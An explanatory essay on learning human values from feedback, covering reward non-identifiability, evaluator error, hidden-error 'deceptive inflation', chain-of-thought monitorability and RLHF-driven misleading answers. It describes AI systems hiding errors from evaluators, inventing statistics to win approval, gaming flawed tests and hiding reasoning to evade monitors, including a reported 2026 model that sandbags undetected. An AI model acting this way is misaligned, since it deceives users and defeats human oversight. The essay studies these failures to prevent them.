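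A patient who always picks the quicker treatment may value speed and choose well. She may instead value comfort and wrongly believe that quicker treatments hurt less, or she may even detest speed and choose the worst option every time. All three explanations predict the same choices in every possible case, so offering her a better-chosen set of treatments won't show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit, isn't enough to identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Running any correct account of a person produces the person's behaviour, so no correct account can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But some absurd accounts are almost as short as that description. One takes the description and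 adds that the person values doing exactly what it predicts and always succeeds. Another adds that the person values nothing and acts from habit, and a third adds that the person values doing the opposite and always fails. Each addition takes a small, fixed number of bits, however complicated the person is.

The account that people would recognise as true also has to fit the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that it is probably longer, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. If they are right, it could start out much less likely than the absurd accounts. For example, if an observer halves an account's probability for each additional bit, an account that is 30 bits longer than an absurd one starts out about a billion times less likely, and no observation of behaviour can change that ratio.

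A comparison with physics gives some reason to doubt this. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions. They could also make absurd divisions, such as a law that lists everything that happens, but a preference for simple theories seems to be enough to rule these out. If the brain contains something like values and a procedure for acting on them, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may contain both, and pointing to the values would take few extra bits. Even then, the recognisable account would at best be about as short as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would still not favour it.

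Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions constantly. If a friend orders a dish, grimaces and says she wishes she had chosen something else, we infer that she regrets the order rather than that she enjoys complaining. An AI system could use similar assumptions, though nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Some researchers accept that any such assumption will sometimes be wrong, but think a system could still use a rough one to learn a useful part of what people value, as people learn from one another.

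The theorem covers speech as well as choices, because explaining oneself is also behaviour. When a patient says she would gladly wait a week for a less painful treatment, a system needs some reason to believe that she means it and knows what she wants. Judging reasons therefore still requires an assumption linking what people say to what they value. That assumption can be easier to accept, because "people usually mean what they say about their reasons" seems safer than "people usually choose what is best for them".

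### Learning how evaluators make mistakes

Researchers can observe an evaluator's mistakes directly if they know what the evaluator is trying to achieve. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a goal, asked for feedback based on it, and used the errors to estimate how reliable their feedback was. They then used that estimate to interpret feedback about an unknown goal. Their measure of reliability, also called β, is zero for someone who chooses at random and grows without limit as the person approaches perfection.

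In the basic experiments, the system first used five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions to estimate how reliable the feedback was. It then received five pieces of feedback about the real reward, which it had to find among 1,000 candidates. On simple simulated navigation tasks, systems that used the estimated reliability did about as well as systems given the true value. When feedback was poor, systems using the estimate did much better than those that assumed a standard value of 1.

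Overestimating people's rationality did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone inattentively picks the worse of two options, which differ by 1 in value. If the system assumes a β of 1, that slip has a 27% chance under the true reward function and a 50% chance under a rival function on which the options are equally good. The slip therefore nearly doubles the odds of the rival over the true function. If the system assumes a β of 10, the slip has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 under the true function. It then multiplies those odds by about 11,000, which could outweigh a good deal of accurate feedback.

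Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations carried more information than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when people performed badly. They also report that the method helped in a user study and in simulations of people with systematic biases instead of random lapses.

Calibration answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument only if we assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal and when expressing their own values. This is plausible for slips of attention, but less so for wishful thinking or a wish to appear generous, which depend on having something personal at stake. A single reliability figure also can't represent a patient who judges exercise advice well and drug interactions badly.

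### What reasons and comments add

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, but a sentence can carry more. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-letter comment might contain about 100 bits. Most of them concern the choice of words, and only the part that depends on the writer's values helps a system learn those values.

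In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues used a mushroom-picking game to compare instructions with descriptions. Each mushroom has features such as being green or spotted, and each of the six features is worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. A speaker who knows these values helps a listener who doesn't, either by giving an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2.

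If all five values are equally likely, a description that identifies one of them conveys log2(5), or 2.3, bits. There are 5^6, or 15,625, possible sets of values, so identifying the right set takes 13.9 bits, which six descriptions can provide. A system that received only yes-or-no verdicts would need at least 14 of them if they were always right and at least 74 if they were right 75% of the time.

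An instruction is more useful than a description if the listener has only one choice to make. In simulations of that case, listeners given instructions scored 1.75 points on average, the highest score possible. As the number of choices that the listener had to make alone rose towards ten, descriptions did better, because a description, such as how much the colour blue is worth, applies to every patch of mushrooms. A verdict on a single answer is more like an instruction. If a patient approves of one treatment, the system learns little about what the patient would want for the next illness, whereas "I can put up with pain, but I can't miss work" applies to both illnesses.

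A listener can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. Somebody who says they ate some of the cookies usually means that they didn't eat all of them. If the speaker mentions blue, the listener can infer that blue probably matters more than the features the speaker ignored. But this inference can be wrong if the speaker mentioned blue only because a blue mushroom was in front of them. Sumers and colleagues reduce this risk by having the listener estimate both the speaker's values and how far ahead the speaker is thinking. They report that the listener recovered people's reward functions in an online experiment.

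The gain is larger than it would be for real values, because the speaker knows every value exactly, each is one of five numbers, and both sides agree on what the words mean. A patient who says that a treatment "felt risky" could mean the side effects, the doctor's manner or something a relative once went through. The system has to interpret the comment using what it already knows about people, and if it does this badly, it may become very confident in the wrong value.

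Reasons can also add information when evaluators only read them and still answer yes or no. In Yuan and colleagues' game with the robot scouts, participants gave three yes-or-no answers in each of about 18 rounds. Those answers could carry at most about 54 bits, and ranking four goals takes log2(24), or 4.6 bits. Without explanations, the scouts still got many pairs of goals in the wrong order, which shows that answers can convey far less information than their maximum. Explanations improved the ranking even though participants had the same possible answers.

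In Xing's terms, those explanations raised β. A persuasive explanation could instead change η, making people more likely to say yes to a route whether or not it suited their priorities. Either change could raise approval, but only the rise in β would make people's answers a better guide to their values.

### What would measure it

None of these works measures how much people's judgements of AI explanations convey about their values. The closest is Xing's analysis of an older perception experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters knew the right answers, Xing could calculate that each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people averaged 2.2 seconds on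 ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest comparisons. Recording response times could therefore help developers separate near-ties from clear preferences, although a flaw that evaluators don't notice may not slow them down.

A similar experiment on values could assign priorities to the participants, as Yuan and colleagues did. Participants would judge realistic answers from a language model, some with explanations, and give either a verdict alone or a verdict with a comment. Researchers would calculate how many bits each kind of feedback conveyed about the assigned priorities. Because the priorities would be assigned, the results would probably overstate how much people convey about their own values.

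To study people's own values, researchers could ask for a judgement under ordinary conditions, then give the same people the missing facts, expert advice and several days to reconsider. The informed judgement would stand in for their intended values. This requires the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behaviour, but most people would probably accept it. The researchers would need to report results on comparisons with hidden flaws separately. If one comparison in ten has a hidden flaw, and evaluators are right about 90% of ordinary comparisons and 50% of those with a hidden flaw, their overall accuracy is still 86%. Each judgement carries about half a bit of information on an ordinary comparison and none on a comparison with a hidden flaw.

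The experiment should also vary the number of evaluators, because adding people cancels out independent mistakes but not shared ones. If accuracy kept rising with more evaluators, developers could get the missing information by collecting more labels. If it levelled off early, more labels from similar people would add almost nothing, and developers would have to change what the evaluators know or can see.

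## Whether evaluators see what they need to judge

Evaluators often see only part of what an AI system did. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands and leave a short log, and a chatbot may draw on web pages that its user never opens. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what a system learns from RLHF under these conditions. In their model, the system has access to the state of the world at every step, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as lines in a log. Different sequences of states can produce the same log, so the evaluator estimates how likely each sequence is and rates the log by their average value, weighted by those probabilities.

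This evaluator is better than most real ones. They know what each history would be worth to them and, apart from random slips, prefer the log with the higher average value, so any problems come from what they can't see and what they assume about it.

### An assistant that hides its errors

In the main example, a user asks an assistant to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the driver scores 1 point and installing CUDA adds 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also try to install CUDA with an extra instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because the user dislikes not being told.

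If a log shows only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely rates the log at −2.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors is worth 11 points when the installation succeeds and −5 when it fails, an average of 3. The evaluator sees these outcomes as worth 11 and −2, an average of 4.5. An ordinary installation is worth 3.5 and appears so to the evaluator, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors even though doing so is worth less on average. The table compares this case with one where CUDA rarely installs and the evaluator is more suspicious.

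| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (evaluator 50% sure that silence hides a failure) | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (evaluator 90% sure that silence hides a failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

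Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The assistant's behaviour gets a higher rating than the best behaviour would, and it also increases the evaluator's average overestimate of the result, here from 0 to 1.5 points. Behaviour can meet this definition even if the assistant intends nothing.

When CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious evaluator underestimates the value of stopping by 5.4 points, so the assistant tries to install CUDA in full view to show that it isn't hiding a failure. The installation will probably fail, and trying it leaves the user 3.5 points worse off. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: giving up true value to reduce the evaluator's underestimate. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving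 how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

More suspicion helps in the first case. Once the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence hides a failure, they correctly judge an ordinary installation to be best. In the second case, more suspicion only replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification, and training never favors stopping. Hiding errors sometimes produces a visible success and otherwise produces the same log as stopping, so it always looks better to the evaluator.

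Trusting the assistant can also teach it the wrong behavior. In another example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. Suppose NumPy is worth 5 points, a failure loses 1 point and the chance of success is one half. The assistant should try, because it gains 2 points on average. But doing nothing also prints nothing, so an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success gives doing nothing 4.5 points, and training teaches the assistant to do nothing. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user finds annoying.

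These two failures cover every case of a certain kind. For any behaviour,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training selects the behaviour that looks best to evaluators, while the behaviour that is actually best looks worse to them and is worth more. Then apparent value minus true value must be higher for the selected behaviour than for the best one. Compared with the best behaviour, evaluators overestimate the selected one more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. This theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It applies to DPO as well as to training with a separate reward model.

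Lang and colleagues confirmed the predictions by training systems in these two small worlds with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four settings they tabulated. This tests the mathematics but does not show how often real evaluators hold beliefs that produce these failures. However, Wen and colleagues reported that trained models can mislead people who are short of time or expertise.

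The purpose of evaluation is to find out how the system behaves, so we can't assume that evaluators already know. An evaluator who knew exactly how it behaves, and who reasoned perfectly, would rate it correctly on average without seeing any log.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Ordinary RLHF treats a rating of the log as a rating of what happened. Developers could instead tell the training procedure what evaluators see and what they believe when they see it. Lang and colleagues ask how much the system could then learn from unlimited comparisons. Their answer is that the feedback fits any set of values of the form

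G̃ = G + G′ + c

G gives the true value of each history. The constant c is added to every history's value, so it doesn't change which history is best. G′ is a difference in value that the evaluator can't express. For every log the evaluator might see, G′ must average to zero under their beliefs. It must also be possible to produce G′ by assigning rewards to individual states and adding them up along each history.

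Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. B averages values over the evaluator's beliefs, and its kernel, ker B, contains everything that averages to zero. Γ adds up rewards along a history, and its image, im Γ, contains everything Γ can produce. The ambiguity is a linear subspace, so if it contains a difference, it also contains every multiple of that difference, and an error in what the system learns can be any size.

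The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, a rating of 11 is consistent with both being worth 11. It is equally consistent with success being worth 111 when errors are suppressed and −89 when they are not. A system that learned the second pair of values would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited feedback.

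The ambiguity vanishes when zero is the only difference that meets both conditions. This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't see everything. In the NumPy example, the evaluator confuses only two histories, installing NumPy silently and stopping after Python. They can see failed attempts at NumPy, both with and without Python. Comparing a failure alone with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the value. Adding that amount back to the value of the history with Python and a failure gives the value of installing Python and stopping. If the evaluator rates the silent log 4.5 points above that, and is 90% sure that silence means success, NumPy must be worth 5 points.

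In the simulations, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successes was luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the method can do worse than ordinary RLHF, because some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour.

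If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the values a system learns. This is reassuring when a log has a few possible explanations. But in a realistic setting, nobody could write down the probability an evaluator gives to every possible history of a computer, and evaluators don't think that way.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features, the broader properties that people care about. They assume that a history's value is a weighted sum:

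value = Σ (how far each feature is present × how much the evaluator values it)

The evaluator's rating has the same form, but it depends on how strongly they believe each feature is present. Feedback then counts as evidence about what the evaluator thinks happened. The evaluators who wrongly thought the robot hand had grasped its object would still be teaching it to grasp.

The patient on warfarin shows how this could work. Suppose pain relief is worth 1 point to the patient and a serious risk of bleeding is worth −5. Following the ibuprofen answer brings both, so its true value is −4. The patient doesn't know about the bleeding risk and rates the answer at 1. Ordinary RLHF would learn that the answer is good, but a system that knew what the patient believed would learn only that pain relief is worth 1.

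The system would still have learned nothing about bleeding. If the patient later rates a treatment at −4, knowing that it brings both relief and bleeding, the system can calculate that bleeding is worth −5 and lower its estimate of the ibuprofen answer to −4. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a linear combination of those that evaluators believe they have seen. Evaluators can be wrong about any particular answer, as long as they have had every relevant feature in mind somewhere across their judgements.

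The exact version of the proposal requires developers to know everything except the weights: which features the evaluator thinks in, how much of each is present in every history, and how much the evaluator believes is present given every observation. Wrong assumptions about the evaluator's beliefs can be worse than not knowing them. If the system assumed that the patient knew about the bleeding, it would conclude from the same rating of 1 that the patient doesn't mind bleeding at all. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, because the patient would make the same choice in either case.

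Lang and Forré therefore look for a less demanding condition. Developers could use a larger set of features, provided that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's own features allow. They propose that future experiments build this set from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might translate into human concepts through a simple linear map. This relies on a weaker form of the hope that models already know human values, since the model must represent people's concepts but need not be guided by them. A larger set is more likely to include the evaluator's own features, but it leaves more weights to determine from the same feedback.

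The framework treats a lack of skill the same as a lack of access. A person can read every line of a proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Showing evaluators more of what the system did helps only if they can tell from it whether the features they care about are present.

### Whether the system's reasoning supplies the missing facts

Evaluators could also question the system about the facts that matter to their ratings. Lang and colleagues think this would help, but their theory does not cover the system's replies because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. They set aside the harder case of an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports that the investments are growing when they are shrinking. Explanations raise the same difficulty because the system writes them, so their usefulness depends partly on how faithful they are.

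Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, picked at random. They keep only the cases where the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the model's reasons would mention it.

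Faithfulness varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but tested them only with hints that appealed to somebody's opinion.

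In other experiments, researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert mistakes or reword it, then check whether the answer changes. If it never does, the text probably wasn't producing it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment that corrupted individual steps and found that they stopped influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through the chain. Another experiment found two competing routes to an answer, one through reasoning and one through recall. In models trained to imitate a larger model, recall dominated, and the chain of thought was often a plausible justification for an answer the model had already retrieved.

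These tests measure different things, so their results don't combine into a single rate. *Lie to Me* concludes from earlier experiments that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is laid out, as well as on the model. A developer who measures it on mathematics questions therefore can't assume the same figure for medical advice.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that training models only on whether their answers were correct lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the text before it describes how the model reached it. This result is a problem for developers who want to avoid training the chain of thought directly, since it suggests that reasoning can become less faithful even when misleading reasoning isn't specifically rewarded.

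### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, which might then persuade it. The chain would omit the professor's influence but accurately show the steps that led to the answer, so an evaluator could still find a weak step. A model may also mention the professor without having relied on the opinion, so looking for words from the hint can mislead in both directions. The paper's experiments use three small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, on multi-step questions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also argued that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is unfaithful by such tests.

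The reply is convincing for error-checking. If a chain contains a false claim about a drug and the answer depends on it, an evaluator can mark the claim false without knowing what first led the model to the drug. Teaching values is harder, because the omitted influence may be the one evaluators most need to judge. Suppose a system recommends a clinic because its name appeared in an advertisement, then writes three true and relevant reasons for choosing it. A patient who approves of those reasons reveals something about what they value, but their approval also reinforces the system's tendency to follow advertisements, which they had no chance to object to.

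For safety, researchers often ask about monitorability instead of faithfulness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. As *Lie to Me* recounts, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. A model could also score badly on faithfulness because it leaves out many harmless influences, yet always record anything a monitor would want to know.

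### Rewarding the reasoning

If a model's reasoning contains useful information, evaluators might judge it during training and discourage bad reasons directly. But rewarding a model for reasoning that looks aligned can teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

Suppose evaluators give the friendly ibuprofen answer 1 point and the answer that asks about other medicines 0.6 points. In its chain of thought, the system sometimes writes that it will skip the question because asking would annoy the patient. Evaluators who read this deduct 0.7 points.

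| What the system does | Score if evaluators judge only the answer | Score if they also judge the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the question and writes down why | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Skips the question and doesn't write down why | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Asks about other medicines | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When evaluators judge the chain of thought, asking the question scores higher than openly skipping it, as they hoped, but silently skipping it still scores highest. If they judge only the answer, the system also learns to skip the question, but nothing discourages it from writing down why, and a monitor could find that explanation. Evaluators could remove the advantage of silence by deducting 0.7 whenever the system failed to ask, whatever it wrote. But they would have to notice the missing question from the answer itself, so they wouldn't need the chain of thought to detect the omission.

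The reasoning is most useful to evaluators who can't spot a fault in the answer, but a system can satisfy these same evaluators by changing only the reasoning. If developers leave the chain of thought out of the reward, they preserve it as evidence but lose the chance to correct the system's reasons directly.

The outcome also depends on what the system tends to write before this training, because training can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs. A system that almost never skips the question silently might learn to ask it before discovering that it can stay silent. Some researchers defend milder interventions, such as favouring readable reasoning and penalising words used in strange ways. They would rather have the model imitate good examples of reasoning than reward whatever satisfies a grader. These interventions affect how a model expresses its reasoning more than which motives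 it admits to, so they should put less pressure on it to conceal anything.

Accidents at two companies give some evidence of how much damage limited grading does. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that an automated check found graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. The company found no clear drop in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure. In an outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with the analysis.

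Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought while training Claude Mythos, and Redwood Research records an earlier error of the same kind in the training of Opus 4.6. The earlier error affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

The OpenAI result makes it unlikely that just any contact between graders and a model's reasoning is enough to ruin the model. It is weaker evidence about deliberately teaching values by judging a model's reasoning, because the pressure would be much greater and would last throughout training.

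### Keeping the reasoning readable

In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described the chain of thought as a new but fragile opportunity for safety, and they want developers to preserve its usefulness. They argue that current models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so the text must then contain much of that reasoning. They ask developers to measure how well the chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

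OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training methods, data or scale could weaken it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, while other systems should monitor the model for misaligned actions and be able to pause a training run. The guidelines thus keep the chain of thought as evidence but withhold it from the systems that set rewards.

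This separation has not prevented monitorability from falling. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

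OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed the model to try. The company found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

The last point doesn't offset the fall in monitorability. According to a passage from Astra's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's standard evaluations measure how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's misbehaviour. These evaluations also showed a decrease. A model that misbehaves less often can still be harder to catch when it does, and if some misbehaviour escapes the monitors, the evidence that it misbehaves less often is weaker.

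The cause of the decrease isn't clear from these results. Besides grading, a model's architecture may also threaten readable reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at the reported use of looped transformers, which run their calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. The experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, not that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

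OpenAI has since given monitorability a larger role in its plans. It said in November 2026 that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the company's leaders have proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, with monitorability as the main test for passing the first limit. They chose it because they had found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If that continues, evaluators will get less help from a model's unrewarded reasoning just as its work becomes harder to judge unaided.

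### Judging a separate explanation

Developers could try to avoid the dilemma by having the model reason in a chain of thought that evaluators never judge, then write a separate explanation for them to judge. Any pressure to please evaluators would mainly affect the explanation, and monitors could still read the chain of thought.

Judging an explanation protects the chain of thought better than judging the chain directly, though not completely, because the same network usually writes both. But the system still controls what the explanation includes. In the ibuprofen example, an explanation that left out the decision to skip the question would score as well as a chain of thought that omitted it did.

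Some evidence suggests that models already disclose less in the text meant for readers than in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar divergence between thinking and final answers in open-weight reasoning models. These findings concern existing models' answers, not explanations written under this proposal, so they show only that a separate explanation may not repeat what the chain contains.

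Developers might compare the explanation with the chain of thought and penalise any explanation that contradicted the chain or omitted something important from it. If the penalty affected the reward, however, the system could avoid it either by making the explanation more honest or by keeping the awkward thought out of the chain too.

Developers could instead use the comparison only as an audit, with no effect on the reward. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 75 explain themselves honestly, 20 write misleading explanations but reveal the truth in their chains, and 5 mislead in both. Rejecting the 20 that the audit catches reduces the share of misleading models from 25% to about 6%, but the audit can't detect the remaining 5. If developers keep changing the training until a model passes the audit, they also select for models with clean chains, although much more weakly than if they had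 rewarded clean chains in every training episode.

An explanation can help evaluators even if it doesn't faithfully describe the system's reasons. For example, a system might explain that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. This is true whatever led the system to write it, and a patient can check it with a pharmacist. Once the patient knows about the risk, their judgement of the answer better reflects what they value. There is no comparable outside check for a claim about the system's motives, such as that it recommended ibuprofen only because it works quickly.

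Evaluators could therefore give credit only for claims that they or someone else had verified. This would make it harder for a system to earn approval with invented facts or flattering accounts of its motives. It would help less with omissions, because an explanation can be entirely true and still leave out the fact that would have changed the evaluator's mind. The patient could ask the pharmacist about warfarin, but would have no reason to if the explanation never mentioned other medicines.

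## Whether training on approval produces manipulation

A system can learn to leave warfarin out of its explanations without planning to mislead the patient, because training strengthens any behavior that gets a high score, whether or not the behavior deserves it.

### How it can happen without intent

With the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the best trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form. For any two answers A and B to the same question,

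new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

Here r is the reward model's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds do not change, so training does not favour the better answer.

Suppose a system answers a question about painkillers in three ways. It asks what else the patient is taking 60% of the time, recommends ibuprofen 39% of the time, and recommends ibuprofen with an invented safety statistic 1% of the time. Patients don't see the point of the question, so asking it scores 1, the same as a plain recommendation. The statistic impresses them, so the answer containing it scores 3. If λ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that answer against each of the others by about 55. The system then asks the question 39% of the time, gives the plain recommendation 25% of the time, and includes the invented statistic 36% of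 the time. It still asks the question about one and a half times as often as it gives the plain recommendation. If developers start another round from this model and the scores don't change, the share of answers with the invented statistic reaches 97%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the system wants or knows about the patient.

An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero, however well it scored. The formula therefore supports only the claim that training strengthens ways of winning approval that the system already finds by chance, or can reach from there in small steps. This is weaker than the AI researcher Micah Carroll's claim, in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that a system trained on human feedback has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary".

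Ordinary correction can also make a system's remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers are wrong and evaluators catch half of the mistakes. If training corrects all the mistakes they catch, 15 wrong answers remain, and evaluators approve every one. The share of wrong answers they approve has doubled from 50% to 100%, but the number they approve is still 15 and the system is more accurate. Evidence of manipulation should therefore include a rise in the number of undetected mistakes, as well as in the share of mistakes that go undetected.

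Models can develop something closer to intent as training goes on. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and scored the programs with tests that had known loopholes. One trick was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every check succeeds. The programs' pass rate on these flawed tests rose to 86%, while their score on complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

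In one sequence of examples, the model used the trick at step 40 of training and treated it as a real solution. At step 80, its chain of thought expressed doubt. By step 140, it wrote that the program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Beigi and colleagues found that the model's ability to distinguish correct programs from those that only pass the tests generally emerged before cheating became frequent. When they suppressed the corresponding patterns in the model's internal activity, it cheated less. The graders were automatic tests, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to predict people's mistakes.

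### People judging answers and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human evaluators. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

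The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. They paid $3 for a correct judgement of a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, a fully confident judgement earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Evaluators judged outputs from the same models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them.

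For the reading task, the researchers used one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

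| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After one of the training runs on the reading task, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. In programming, training lowered their accuracy from 68.7% to 54.3%. If they had been equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect programs, each judgement would have gone from carrying about 0.10 bits of information about correctness to about 0.005.

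The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the model failed. The number of undetected mistakes probably rose as well. On the reading task with general preferences, about half of the answers were wrong both before and after training. If the approval rates in the table hold for all the wrong answers, undetected mistakes rose from roughly 22 to 35 per 100 answers.

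Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators could explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. Evaluators also spent longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

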